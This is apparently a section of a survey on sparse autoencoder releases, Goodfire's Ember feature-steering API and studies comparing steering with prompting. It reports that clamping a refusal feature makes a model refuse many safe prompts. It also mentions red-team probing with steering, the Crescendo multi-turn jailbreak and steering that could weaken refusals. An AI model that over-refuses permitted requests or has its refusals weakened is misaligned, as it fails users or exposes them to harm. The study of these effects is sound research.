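| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | All for 2B and 9B | 16,000 to 1 million | Google's own |
| Llama Scope, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32,000 or 128,000 | Public web text |
| Goodfire, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | One per model | About 65,000 (70B) | Public chatbot conversations |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | All | 16,000 to 1 million | Google's own, plus chats |
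| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | Qwen's own |

The licences differ too. Google released both Gemma suites under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use with attribution, but the Gemma 2 models have a separate licence. Goodfire's SAE for the 70-billion-parameter model is under Meta's Llama 3.3 Community License, and Qwen uses its own licence. A company building on a suite therefore has to check the terms for both the SAE and the model.

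### How people use a release

Users who want full control can download the weights. SAELens, an open-source Python library, loads an SAE from two names, one for the release and one for the SAE itself. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page gives the example `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small`, which selects an SAE for layer 12 with about 16,000 features, a small number of which are active at a time. The user then runs Gemma on some text and passes the layer 12 activations through the SAE's encoder to read the features, or adds a feature's direction at that layer to steer the model.

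For most purposes, the page recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features and a medium number active, between 30 and 60 per token. Circuit analysis needs transcoders at every layer, which takes so much computation that Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests considering the smallest dictionaries. A whole suite would also take up a lot of disk space. The SAELens documentation, in Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, lists 81,920 features at each layer of Qwen3.5-27B. With 5,120 numbers per activation vector and four bytes per number, that is about 3.4 GB per layer, or 215 GB for all 64 layers.

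Neuronpedia is a website where people can explore features without downloading anything. Each feature has a page with passages that activate it and usually a label written by a language model. For many models, visitors can also enter their own text or steer in the browser. In late 2025, Neuronpedia announced support for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B SAE in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Users can send the model's name, the SAE's name and a prompt to the site's API to get the most active features. Neuronpedia added steering for the model on November 22.

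A file of SAE weights has no labels for its features. Goodfire's model card directed users to the Ember software for labels, so people who downloaded the SAE still depended on a commercial service to find out what each feature meant. Neuronpedia generated labels and lets anyone export them. It also used newer language models to rewrite many labels for the first Gemma suite, which can improve a release long after its weights are final.

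Hosted access has limits. For the Llama model, the API accepted at most four prompts of 256 tokens per request, which is enough for experiments but too little for most production traffic. In mid-2026, Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page let visitors browse features but not run new text through the model.

### Why Google released a second suite

By the time Gemma Scope 2 came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given basic SAE research lower priority, after disappointing results in comparisons with simpler methods. The team acknowledged this in its announcement and said it hoped the suite would still be useful to others.

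The two decisions are consistent if research on SAEs is distinguished from research that uses them. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new SAE designs but still interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in real tasks such as debugging strange behaviour. They cite a surge in such work and say the quality of research based on the first suite encouraged them. Outside researchers needed new SAEs to study Gemma 3, because the first suite works only with Gemma 2.

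Google was also one of the few organisations that could pay to train sparse autoencoders at this scale. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much data as the first suite. Other laboratories can download the results instead of paying to train their own.

The release also leaves open how useful SAEs are. McDougall and colleagues suggest that users work on problems such as comparing feature steering with contrastive vectors and finding practical tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines. They note that researchers still have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

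### Who the users are

Most of the visible users are researchers. Google DeepMind's announcement cites three studies that the first suite enabled, on hallucination, secret information that a model has learned but does not reveal, and training safer models. The second suite came with a Neuronpedia demo, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), that shows safety-relevant features in the largest chat model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the same suite to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", it advertised the timing as convenient for authors replying to reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

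Open weights also let outsiders check the SAEs themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 released SAEs, plus six from Qwen-Scope, to see whether a few extremely large activations distort the usual measure of reconstruction. One SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B left 24% of the variance unexplained overall, but 30% of the variance in what the paper calls content. At layer 6, the two figures were much closer. A user who picked an SAE by its published reconstruction score could therefore overestimate how much useful information it captures.

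Download counts are a poor guide to how much people use a release because they exclude anyone who works through Neuronpedia. In spring 2025, Goodfire's page for its SAE on a 70-billion-parameter model listed only 5 downloads in a month, and in May 2026 Qwen's page for one of its small SAEs listed 168. Neuronpedia added Goodfire's SAE in response to demand, which suggests that many people wanted the features but could not run such a large model themselves.

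Product teams are harder to find among the users. Goodfire built a product on its SAEs before releasing them, and Qwen proposes its suite for model development, but both companies made the SAEs themselves. The clearest engineering use by an outsider is a personal project, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. Its developer trained SAEs on 110 million tokens of programming text per layer to select features for training a draft model, a small model that speeds up generation by proposing the next few tokens for a larger one to check. The developer trained new SAEs instead of downloading an existing suite because SAEs work only with the model they were made for, and Qwen-Scope covers models only up to Qwen3.5.

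## September 2024 to February 2026: Goodfire's commercial steering platform

Goodfire tried to sell a language model that customers could steer by choosing features, which Anthropic had only demonstrated. The company started in San Francisco in 2024 and raised $7 million that August. Its press release on Business Wire, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI*, promised developers precise control over a model's output, with less retraining and less trial and error over prompts. Goodfire opened a public chat preview in September 2024 and launched a commercial API called Ember in December. In February 2026 it announced that both its demo interface and its API were deprecated, meaning it was retiring them.

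### The chat preview

The preview ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, with an SAE on layer 19. Users could see which features had influenced a reply and turn them up or down.

An active feature may have no influence on the reply, so Goodfire ranked features by their estimated effect on it. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. Goodfire took the logit of the token that the model predicted and subtracted the average over all tokens:

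S = logit(predicted token) − mean(all logits)

It then calculated how fast S would rise if feature i became slightly more active at each position t in the text, and added up the results:

score_i = Σ_t ∂S/∂f_i(x_t) = Σ_t d_i · (∂S/∂x_t)

The two sums are equal because raising the activation of feature i by one unit adds d_i to the stream. Subtracting the average keeps off the list any features that raise many logits at once. Users could set a feature to any value between minus and plus the highest activation in Goodfire's labelling data, a much narrower range than Anthropic had tried.

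Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire suspected that the model builds up some concepts over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then find only the part already in the residual stream, and later layers would add the rest regardless of what the user had changed.

Suppressing a behaviour was harder than encouraging it. The SAE often had several near-duplicate features, and its training did little to prevent this because two features at strength ½ incur the same penalty as one at strength 1. Turning up one feature was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but blocking it frequently meant setting several to negative values. This is inconvenient for a commercial product, because businesses probably want to remove unwanted behaviours from a model more often than add new ones.

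When Goodfire mixed web text and other sources into the chat data used for training, many of the resulting features were interpretable but seemed much less suitable for steering. The team guessed that features become interpretable earlier in training than they become useful for steering.

### Building a variant

Ember hosted Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs attached, so customers didn't need their own hardware or SAEs. Developers worked with variants, Goodfire's term for a model plus a list of feature edits. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, a developer could save a variant as JSON and send its edits with ordinary requests from OpenAI's client library. Programs written for OpenAI's models therefore needed few changes.

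An early Goodfire tutorial demonstrates the whole process with an example that makes Llama 3 8B tell jokes. The developer first has to find the right features, and one way is to search their labels by description. A search for pirates returned "Pirate-related language and themes" at the top, with mischievous behaviour and mentions of rum further down. Search depends entirely on the labels, so it will miss a useful feature with a bad label.

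The other way is to give the API two matching sets of example conversations, one to steer away from and one to steer towards. In the tutorial, each set has a single conversation that opens with "Hello how are you?". One continues with an offer of help and the other with a joke that an alligator in a vest is an "investigator". The API returns a list of the features that distinguish the two sets. Unlike a contrastive vector, the list can be read by a person, who can choose features from it.

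A simple comparison returned many irrelevant features, so the developer also described the goal in a few words, and the API reordered the list to match. The top result was "The model is telling a joke or offering to tell one". The third, about the user's turn to speak, was unrelated to humour.

The developer then set the joke feature to 0.5 in a mode called nudging. The alternative, pinning, is the same as clamping. Nudging by an amount a keeps the feature's own activation and adds to it:

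x' = x + a d_i

The formula for nudging follows the tutorial, in which a nudge shifts the activation by a set amount. Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality* instead describes nudging as amplifying a feature where it is already present. An example on the same page casts doubt on that description, because a nudge made the model answer "Hello. How are you?" like a pirate, and a plain greeting should not activate a pirate feature much. If the tutorial is right, nudging adds the same vector at every token, as steering with a contrastive vector does.

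When the developer asked the new variant about the moon, its answer opened with a pun about feeling "spacey" and also put the moon about 2,000 miles away. The distance is about 239,000 miles; 2,000 miles is close to the moon's diameter. A developer who checked only for jokes would have missed the error. The tutorial doesn't include an unsteered answer, so the original model might have made the same mistake.

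The developer saved the variant as "This model got jokes", and anyone in the same organisation could load it. To reverse the effect, the tutorial sets three joke-related features to −0.4 and prompts the model for a joke. The model agreed to tell one, but produced a line about magic dust with no punchline. Goodfire presented this as a complete loss of humour, although the output was still an attempt at a joke.

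Edits could also depend on other features. In one example, the model talked like a pirate only if a whale feature had been active, so it described squids normally and whales in pirate speech. A developer could have the API stop generating when a feature became too strong. With Auto Steer, the developer only described the desired behaviour, and the API picked the features and strengths. This saved work but made it easy to skip looking at the labels.

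LangChain's *ChatGoodfire* documents a connector for LangChain, a library for building AI applications. The connector did not support tool calls or structured output, so it was poorly suited to agents and to programs that need answers in a fixed format.

### Classification

Developers could also read feature activations without changing them, for example to train an SAE probe. The API returned the activations as a table with one row per token and one column per feature. According to Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, the API could also summarise a conversation by each feature's maximum, mean or total activation, or by the number of tokens that activated it.

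For the launch, Goodfire built a classifier of sentiment in financial text from three features of Llama 3.1 8B, labeled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The classifier was a decision tree, which checks one feature after another against a threshold, so a person can follow every step. It reached 75% accuracy, but that figure means little without knowing how often always giving the most common answer would be right. Goodfire suggested, based on what it called initial testing, that these classifiers may be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning.

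### The case for steering

Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, made the company's case for steering in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, published in November 2024. He wrote that developers who rely on prompts soon reach a point where each change brings little improvement and breaks something else. He presented steering as an addition to a good prompt, for behaviour the prompt could not produce.

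He also expected steering to make much fine-tuning unnecessary. Fine-tuning requires a dataset, expertise and money, and the model may learn accidental patterns in the data, whereas changing a feature is about as quick as testing a new prompt. He made an exception for teaching a model new facts, which calls for fine-tuning because steering can only draw on what the model already contains.

Ho's examples relied mostly on a feature's strength being a number. A developer can make replies slightly or much more concise, and the post includes a chart of average reply length at different strengths. A company with ten customer segments could adjust a few features for each one instead of maintaining ten prompts. A customer service agent could offer larger discounts when it detected anger.

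These are a vendor's claims, and Ho did not test any of them against a prompt. Prompts are also less limited than he suggested, since a developer can ask for 50 words or for 100. A developer would have to store and test ten sets of feature strengths, just as they would ten prompts. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's October study had found side effects even at moderate strengths.

Ho also said customers were avoiding fine-tuning because they wanted to iterate quickly and move to newer models. This is a reason to avoid feature steering too. A prompt usually carries over to a new model with some editing, but a variant needs an SAE for that model, and the developer has to find all the features again.

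### Early users

Goodfire named Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early users of Ember. Rakuten's use is the best documented, but its system detects personal data rather than steering the model. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire thanked it for collaboration and feedback.

Haize Labs, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, had worked with Goodfire since before the September preview. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath describes how the two companies used feature steering to probe a model for vulnerabilities. Steering's side effects matter less in this kind of testing than in a customer product, because a tester learns something from a single harmful response even if the steering would make the model useless for ordinary work.

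Researchers used the API too. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution mentions one at the company AE Studio who studied AI consciousness with it.

Goodfire also proposed using Ember to defend against jailbreaks. A conditional edit would turn up the model's refusal feature when it detected signs of a jailbreak. Goodfire tried this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, and claimed a drastic gain in robustness with no loss of performance or speed. Tests on jailbreak prompts alone cannot measure how often such a defence refuses legitimate requests.

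### Removing harmful features

Before the launch, Goodfire removed features related to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, as it later did for its open SAEs. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the SAE features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, or about 2,300 of the latter's roughly 65,500 features. Both figures include dead features, so they do not measure how much harmful material Goodfire found. Most of the harmful material it identified involved graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the real chatbot conversations in the training data.

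Goodfire judged that SAEs for these models added little to dangers such as biological weapons, because the models were not capable enough. It planned to develop safety tests as it moved to stronger models.

Labels do not reliably predict the effects of steering, so a feature with a harmless label might pass the label filter and still weaken a model's refusals. Ho listed as an advantage of steering that it could get a model to engage in ways it had previously been unwilling to, though his example, a version of Llama that discusses its own consciousness at length, was harmless. The filters on inputs and outputs were probably more dependable, because they apply regardless of which features a user has changed.

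### Steering and factual accuracy

In its most informative test of Ember, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B a single question, about the Andromeda Galaxy, while turning up a pirate feature. It then had Claude rate how coherent and pirate-like the answer was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Strength | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Some pirate phrases | No errors mentioned |
| 0.6 | Fully pirate | Mostly correct, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
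| 1.0 | Fully pirate | Many errors, with distances in nautical units |
| 1.4 | Still rated highly | All wrong |

The style changed completely at a strength of around 0.5, and factual errors began to appear at slightly higher strengths. In this example, a developer would have had very little room between a setting that was too weak and one that introduced errors. Goodfire did not know how steering damages the recall of facts.

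Claude kept giving high scores even when every fact was wrong, because the team had not asked it to check the facts. Goodfire itself pointed out this flaw and concluded that people still need to read the outputs. The test covered only one feature and one question, so it does not show how common the problem is, but it does show that a steered model can pass an automatic check while giving completely false answers. A company that wanted a friendlier customer service agent would need to check for this problem.

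The same work found a conflict between Ember's two main uses, steering and classification. Steering worked better with smaller dictionaries, fewer active features and layers near the middle of the model. Classification was likely to benefit from larger dictionaries and, depending on the task, from earlier or later layers. Goodfire did not explain the difference in detail. One plausible reason is that a small dictionary keeps a whole concept in one feature, which makes it easier to steer, while a large one splits the concept into finer features that give a classifier more detail. A provider would then have to train separate SAEs for the two uses or accept a compromise. Goodfire hoped that crosscoders and Matryoshka training might resolve the conflict.

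### The withdrawal

In April 2025, Goodfire raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Ember was still its flagship platform, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026, Goodfire added a line to its old posts saying, without explanation, that it had deprecated the SAE demo interface and API.

In the same month, Myra Deng, the head of product, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) that the company had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short" of prompting and fine-tuning. The team then went back to research on better methods. Deng was explaining how Goodfire chooses its projects, not why it had closed the API, but her account makes disappointing results the most likely reason for the closure.

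Other factors may have contributed to the withdrawal. Llama 3.3 70B was more than a year old by then, and every new model would have required new SAEs and labels. Goodfire had also just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its plans centred on a different product. Neither Deng nor the notice connects these facts to the withdrawal.

Customers had few alternatives to Ember, because no other company appears to have sold feature steering as a general service. Goodfire had advertised Ember as the first hosted API of its kind, and Anthropic had ruled out production use of its own steering beta. Goodfire had released its SAE weights, so the features for the 70B model remained available after Ember closed, and Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page still listed them in 2026.

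### What Goodfire's staff have said about SAEs since

In the podcast, Deng also discussed detectors for hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Goodfire first tried SAE probes for many of these tasks, but activation probes often did better. This surprised her because she had expected a dictionary of clean concepts to help a classifier. The Rakuten system was an exception, which she attributed to noisy training data. She said she was not "down on SAEs at all", but part of the research team was working on what should come after them.

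Her colleague Mark Bissell said that SAEs are useful for seeing what a model contains, but that probes are often better when the team already knows which behaviour it wants to reduce. For instance, an SAE may not learn a single feature for hallucination, and turning down a feature that is too broad might also make the model worse at fiction.

Bissell then steered Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, while it was looking for a bug in a large code base. About 15 seconds after he turned up feature 43205, the model began to write in Gen Z slang while continuing to use its tools. The demo showed that feature steering can run on a very large model in real time, but the effect was again stylistic. Deng said that Goodfire did not want to limit steering to style, and that making a model a better legal reasoner, for example, would take much more sophisticated interventions.

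Bissell and Deng also described colleagues' research relating steering to putting examples in a prompt. Bissell said the results let researchers estimate how strong an intervention must be to match a given number of examples, and Deng called the two methods formally equivalent in the limit. If this equivalence holds widely, it weakens Ho's claim that steering can produce behaviour that prompts cannot.

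### From features to model design

Goodfire's February 2026 funding announcement, *our series b*, describes a "model design environment" for building models deliberately and extracting scientific knowledge from them. Goodfire had already pursued the second aim with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, by working on Evo 2, the institute's model of DNA. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a March episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's technology chief Dan Balsam and chief scientist Tom McGrath explained a shift in research from SAEs to geometric structure, meaning the shapes that related concepts form inside a model. They also presented an early method for reducing hallucinations that uses probes during training.

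By August, Goodfire was selling Silico, a platform for teams that train or fine-tune their own models. Ember had been for developers who used someone else's model. In Silico, an AI agent plans and runs experiments on the customer's model to find out what the model has learned and why it fails. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers. Goodfire also does research for individual clients, at prices that can easily reach seven figures.

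Goodfire still uses features in its marketing. On its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, the company promises to break a model down into interpretable features and to distinguish real understanding from accidental patterns in the data. These vendor claims describe a new use for features, which is to help specialists find out what is wrong with a model before they change its training. Goodfire also still researches steering, and Balsam says the work on geometry is improving it.

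In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata questioned the main reason for using SAEs. He argued that most neurons in modern language models have one central meaning, and that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his preliminary estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. If he is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons directly, without first training a separate dictionary.

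His claim goes well beyond what others accept. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because it may play a different role in combination with others. The same objection applies to SAE features.

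## November 2024 to November 2025: feature steering compared with simpler methods

Goodfire judged its steering API from private experience, and Anthropic's bias study compared features with prompts only in a small appendix. From November 2024, researchers ran larger comparisons that others can repeat because the models are open. Plain prompts gave the best results in most of these comparisons. Feature steering did best on a task where prompts had already failed, and its scores rose when researchers chose features more carefully.

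### Amplifying refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested whether feature steering could make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably without retraining. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and they used Phi-3 Mini, the company's small chat model. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

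To find a refusal feature, the team gave the model a single prompt asking for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and listed the features active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which numbered fewer than 100. They clamped candidates to a value of 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and kept feature 22373, which raised refusals of unsafe prompts most consistently. They didn't rely on feature labels, citing Anthropic's bias study.

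One baseline was a system prompt that advised the model to consider safety before answering. The other was attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that prompt. In the table, Wild Guard is a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them disguised. Crescendo is a jailbreak that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, so a lower success rate is better. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

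| Method | Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Crescendo success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 6% | 56% | 69% | 83% |
| System prompt | 70% | 18% | 29% | 68% | 84% |
| Attention steering | 92% | 56% | 68% | 56% | 69% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 91% | 41% | 43% | 59% | 70% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96% | 68% | 33% | 36% | 36% |

At a clamp of 10, the model refused far more unsafe prompts, but it also refused two in five safe ones. At 12, its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The team found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was giving wrong answers rather than declining to answer. On MMLU, it disproportionately chose option C.

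The system prompt led the model to refuse fewer single unsafe prompts than steering did, but it stopped more of the multi-turn attacks and barely changed accuracy. It did worse on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The model refused 55% of the safe prompts in that set with the system prompt, against 36% with the feature at 10. A developer who also needs correct answers to ordinary questions would still lose much less accuracy with the system prompt.

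Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal could lower accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified one for Western philosophy, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. On Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%. The study did not include a contrastive vector as a baseline, so its results don't establish whether SAE directions do more harm than other directions of the same strength.

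The team suggested steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe, which resembles the jailbreak defence Goodfire proposed for Ember. This would spare most ordinary requests the side effects, but the result would depend heavily on the classifier, which could instead block the prompts it flags.

### Sieve and the regular expressions

In December 2024, the research group Tilde reported a case in which feature steering beat its baselines. The task came from a company that used a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. The company wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text. It had tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers, but had given up on both. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, wrote that the result, if true, was the first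 known use of SAEs on a problem "found-in-the-wild".

In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions, and training took only about nine hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip. They used features to detect regexes and to steer the model away from them. According to Marks, they also compared features with directions from supervised probes, which they trained on datasets they built themselves.

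The task suited feature steering for several reasons. Prompting, usually the hardest baseline to beat, had already failed. The developers also repeated the ban on regexes several times in the system prompt and saw no improvement, though they called this evidence circumstantial. Regexes are concrete and look distinctive, so an SAE trained on code is likely to have a feature for them. A program can also check whether the output contains a regex, so no human or language model has to judge the answer.

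Suppression also disrupts the model less than amplification if it acts only where the unwanted content is present. Clamping a feature to zero changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so the model writes the rest of the program normally. By contrast, Golden Gate Claude and the refusal experiment pushed a feature to a high value at nearly every token.

Regexes look distinctive, which also helps simpler methods. Ordinary software could detect a regex in the output, discard that line and have the model try again. This takes extra computation and some custom code, but steering needs custom code too. Sieve is good evidence that features can solve a narrow engineering problem, but few problems are likely to involve both a concept this simple and a model that ignores instructions about it.

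### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford ran the broadest comparison, *AxBench* (2025). They used Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features to choose 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and two in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

A language model judged each answer on three scales from 0 to 2: how well it included the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

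score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. An unsteered model therefore fails because it never mentions the concept, as does a model that ignores the instruction and only repeats the concept's name. The score is thus a reasonable test of whether steering leaves a model usable.

Steering strength matters a great deal, so the team tried 14 values for each concept. They chose the value that worked best on five instructions and scored it on five others. The table gives the averages over both models.

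| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | Trains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small matrices added to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Contrastive vector | Subtracts average activations | 0.239 |
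| SAE feature | Uses the feature with the concept's label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from examples | Uses the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |
| Activation probe | Steers along the probe's direction | 0.098 |

Prompting beat the labelled SAE feature on about 95% of concepts. The contrastive vector beat the feature on only 59%, and the two had similar scores at the later layer of the 9B model. Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the features stayed at about 0.16 to 0.17. Two small models are not enough to establish a trend, but better instruction-following does help prompting.

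The methods that learned from data used 144 examples per concept, and each set cost less than a cent. Unlike an SAE, they needed someone to name the concept first, but a customer who wants to steer towards a concept has already named it.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept, measured as the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. The labelled features reached 0.695, against 0.942 for contrastive vectors and 0.940 for activation probes. Using the labelled examples to choose a better feature raised detection to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The probes were among the worst steering methods despite their excellent detection, so a direction that detects a concept well is not always good for producing it.

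AxBench has limits as a test of SAEs. The team believed the poor scores were partly due to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. The task also favors prompting, because models can easily follow an instruction to mention a topic. The benchmark does not cover cases like Sieve, which the team acknowledged as a success. Even so, many demonstrations of feature steering, including Goodfire's pirate example, are the kind of task AxBench tests.

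### Choosing features by their effect

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that AxBench's steering tests used the wrong features. They distinguished input features, which respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which influence the words it writes. A feature's label usually describes only the input it responds to.

One of their examples is a feature at layer 8 that activates on the word "primary". When they turned it up, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". At moderate strength, a feature for hair at layer 22 produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at high strength it also made the model repeat one word.

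To find output features, the team multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then amplified the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and looked at which of those tokens ranked highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, its weighted probability is

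P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. If steering takes one of the 20 tokens from very unlikely to the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. Computing the score takes only one model run per feature, because P without steering is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

In Gemma 2, features in the first half of the layers mostly responded to input, and features in the last third mostly affected output. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. The team then ran AxBench's test on the 9B model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

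| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The new scores close 75% to 86% of the gap between SAE features and LoRA, but only 35% to 40% of the gap to prompting. Some of the gain must come from differences between the two set-ups other than feature selection, because the team's scores were higher than AxBench's before they removed any features. Selection accounts for about 70% of the total improvement at layer 20, but only about 25% at layer 31.

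The filtered scores also cover only the features that passed, so a higher average does not help a developer whose concept has no good output feature. Because the score relies on a list of 20 tokens, it suits concepts with a characteristic vocabulary, such as hair. It is less clear how well it would find a feature for honesty or caution, which a model can show in almost any words.

A later paper, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), selects features without the token list, by measuring how much amplifying each one changes the model's next-token predictions. On three models, selecting features this way improved steering by 52.52% over the output score of Arad and colleagues. Among the selected features, the more interpretable ones were no better for steering and sometimes worse. This undermines the idea that users can steer a model well by picking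 features with readable labels, since the features that work best need not be the ones with the clearest labels.

The labels may also be at fault. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each feature in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and looked for the tag this share best predicted. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength for each match.

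With these features and labels, steering at several sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia's labels still did about as badly as before, so an easier test procedure does not explain the improvement. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels account for much of the gain. Simple tags also helped prompting, which still scored higher overall. The two methods had nearly equal concept scores, so steering fell behind mainly on fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for production.

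### The Eiffel Tower Llama

None of these studies explained why Golden Gate Claude had seemed to work so well. In November 2025, Hugging Face published *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025), a careful attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude. The study used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the only clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

The first difficulty was that the right steering strength depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive nonsense. When the user asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

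Louapre tested strengths from 0 to 14 on 50 prompts, and another language model judged the outputs on AxBench's three scales. Strengths below 5 changed nothing. Between 5 and 10, the tower appeared more often, but fluency and relevance dropped. Above 10, the model wrote strings such as "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, a little under twice the feature's maximum.

Anthropic had used up to 10 times the feature's maximum activation, which would be nearly 48 here, far into the range that produces nonsense. Louapre could not explain the difference. Possibly, a feature's maximum is a poor unit for comparing models. The activation vectors at layer 15 have a length of about 15, so a steering strength of 8.5 adds a vector roughly half as long. If the bridge feature's maximum was a twentieth of the length of Claude's activation vectors, 10 times that maximum would also have been about half their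 length.

On 400 new prompts, the steered model scored 0.44 overall, while the unsteered model scored 1.67 with a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. Average fluency was 0.78 with steering and 1.55 with the prompt. Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more often than adding a fixed amount did, although AxBench had found the opposite for Gemma. Less random sampling, combined with a penalty on repeated words, made the steered text more fluent.

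Louapre then tried steering several features at once, in case one feature captured only part of the concept. He found 19 Eiffel Tower features and selected eight from four middle layers. With 15 strengths for each feature, there were about 2.6 billion combinations, too many to test. He instead used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of the score from the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next one.

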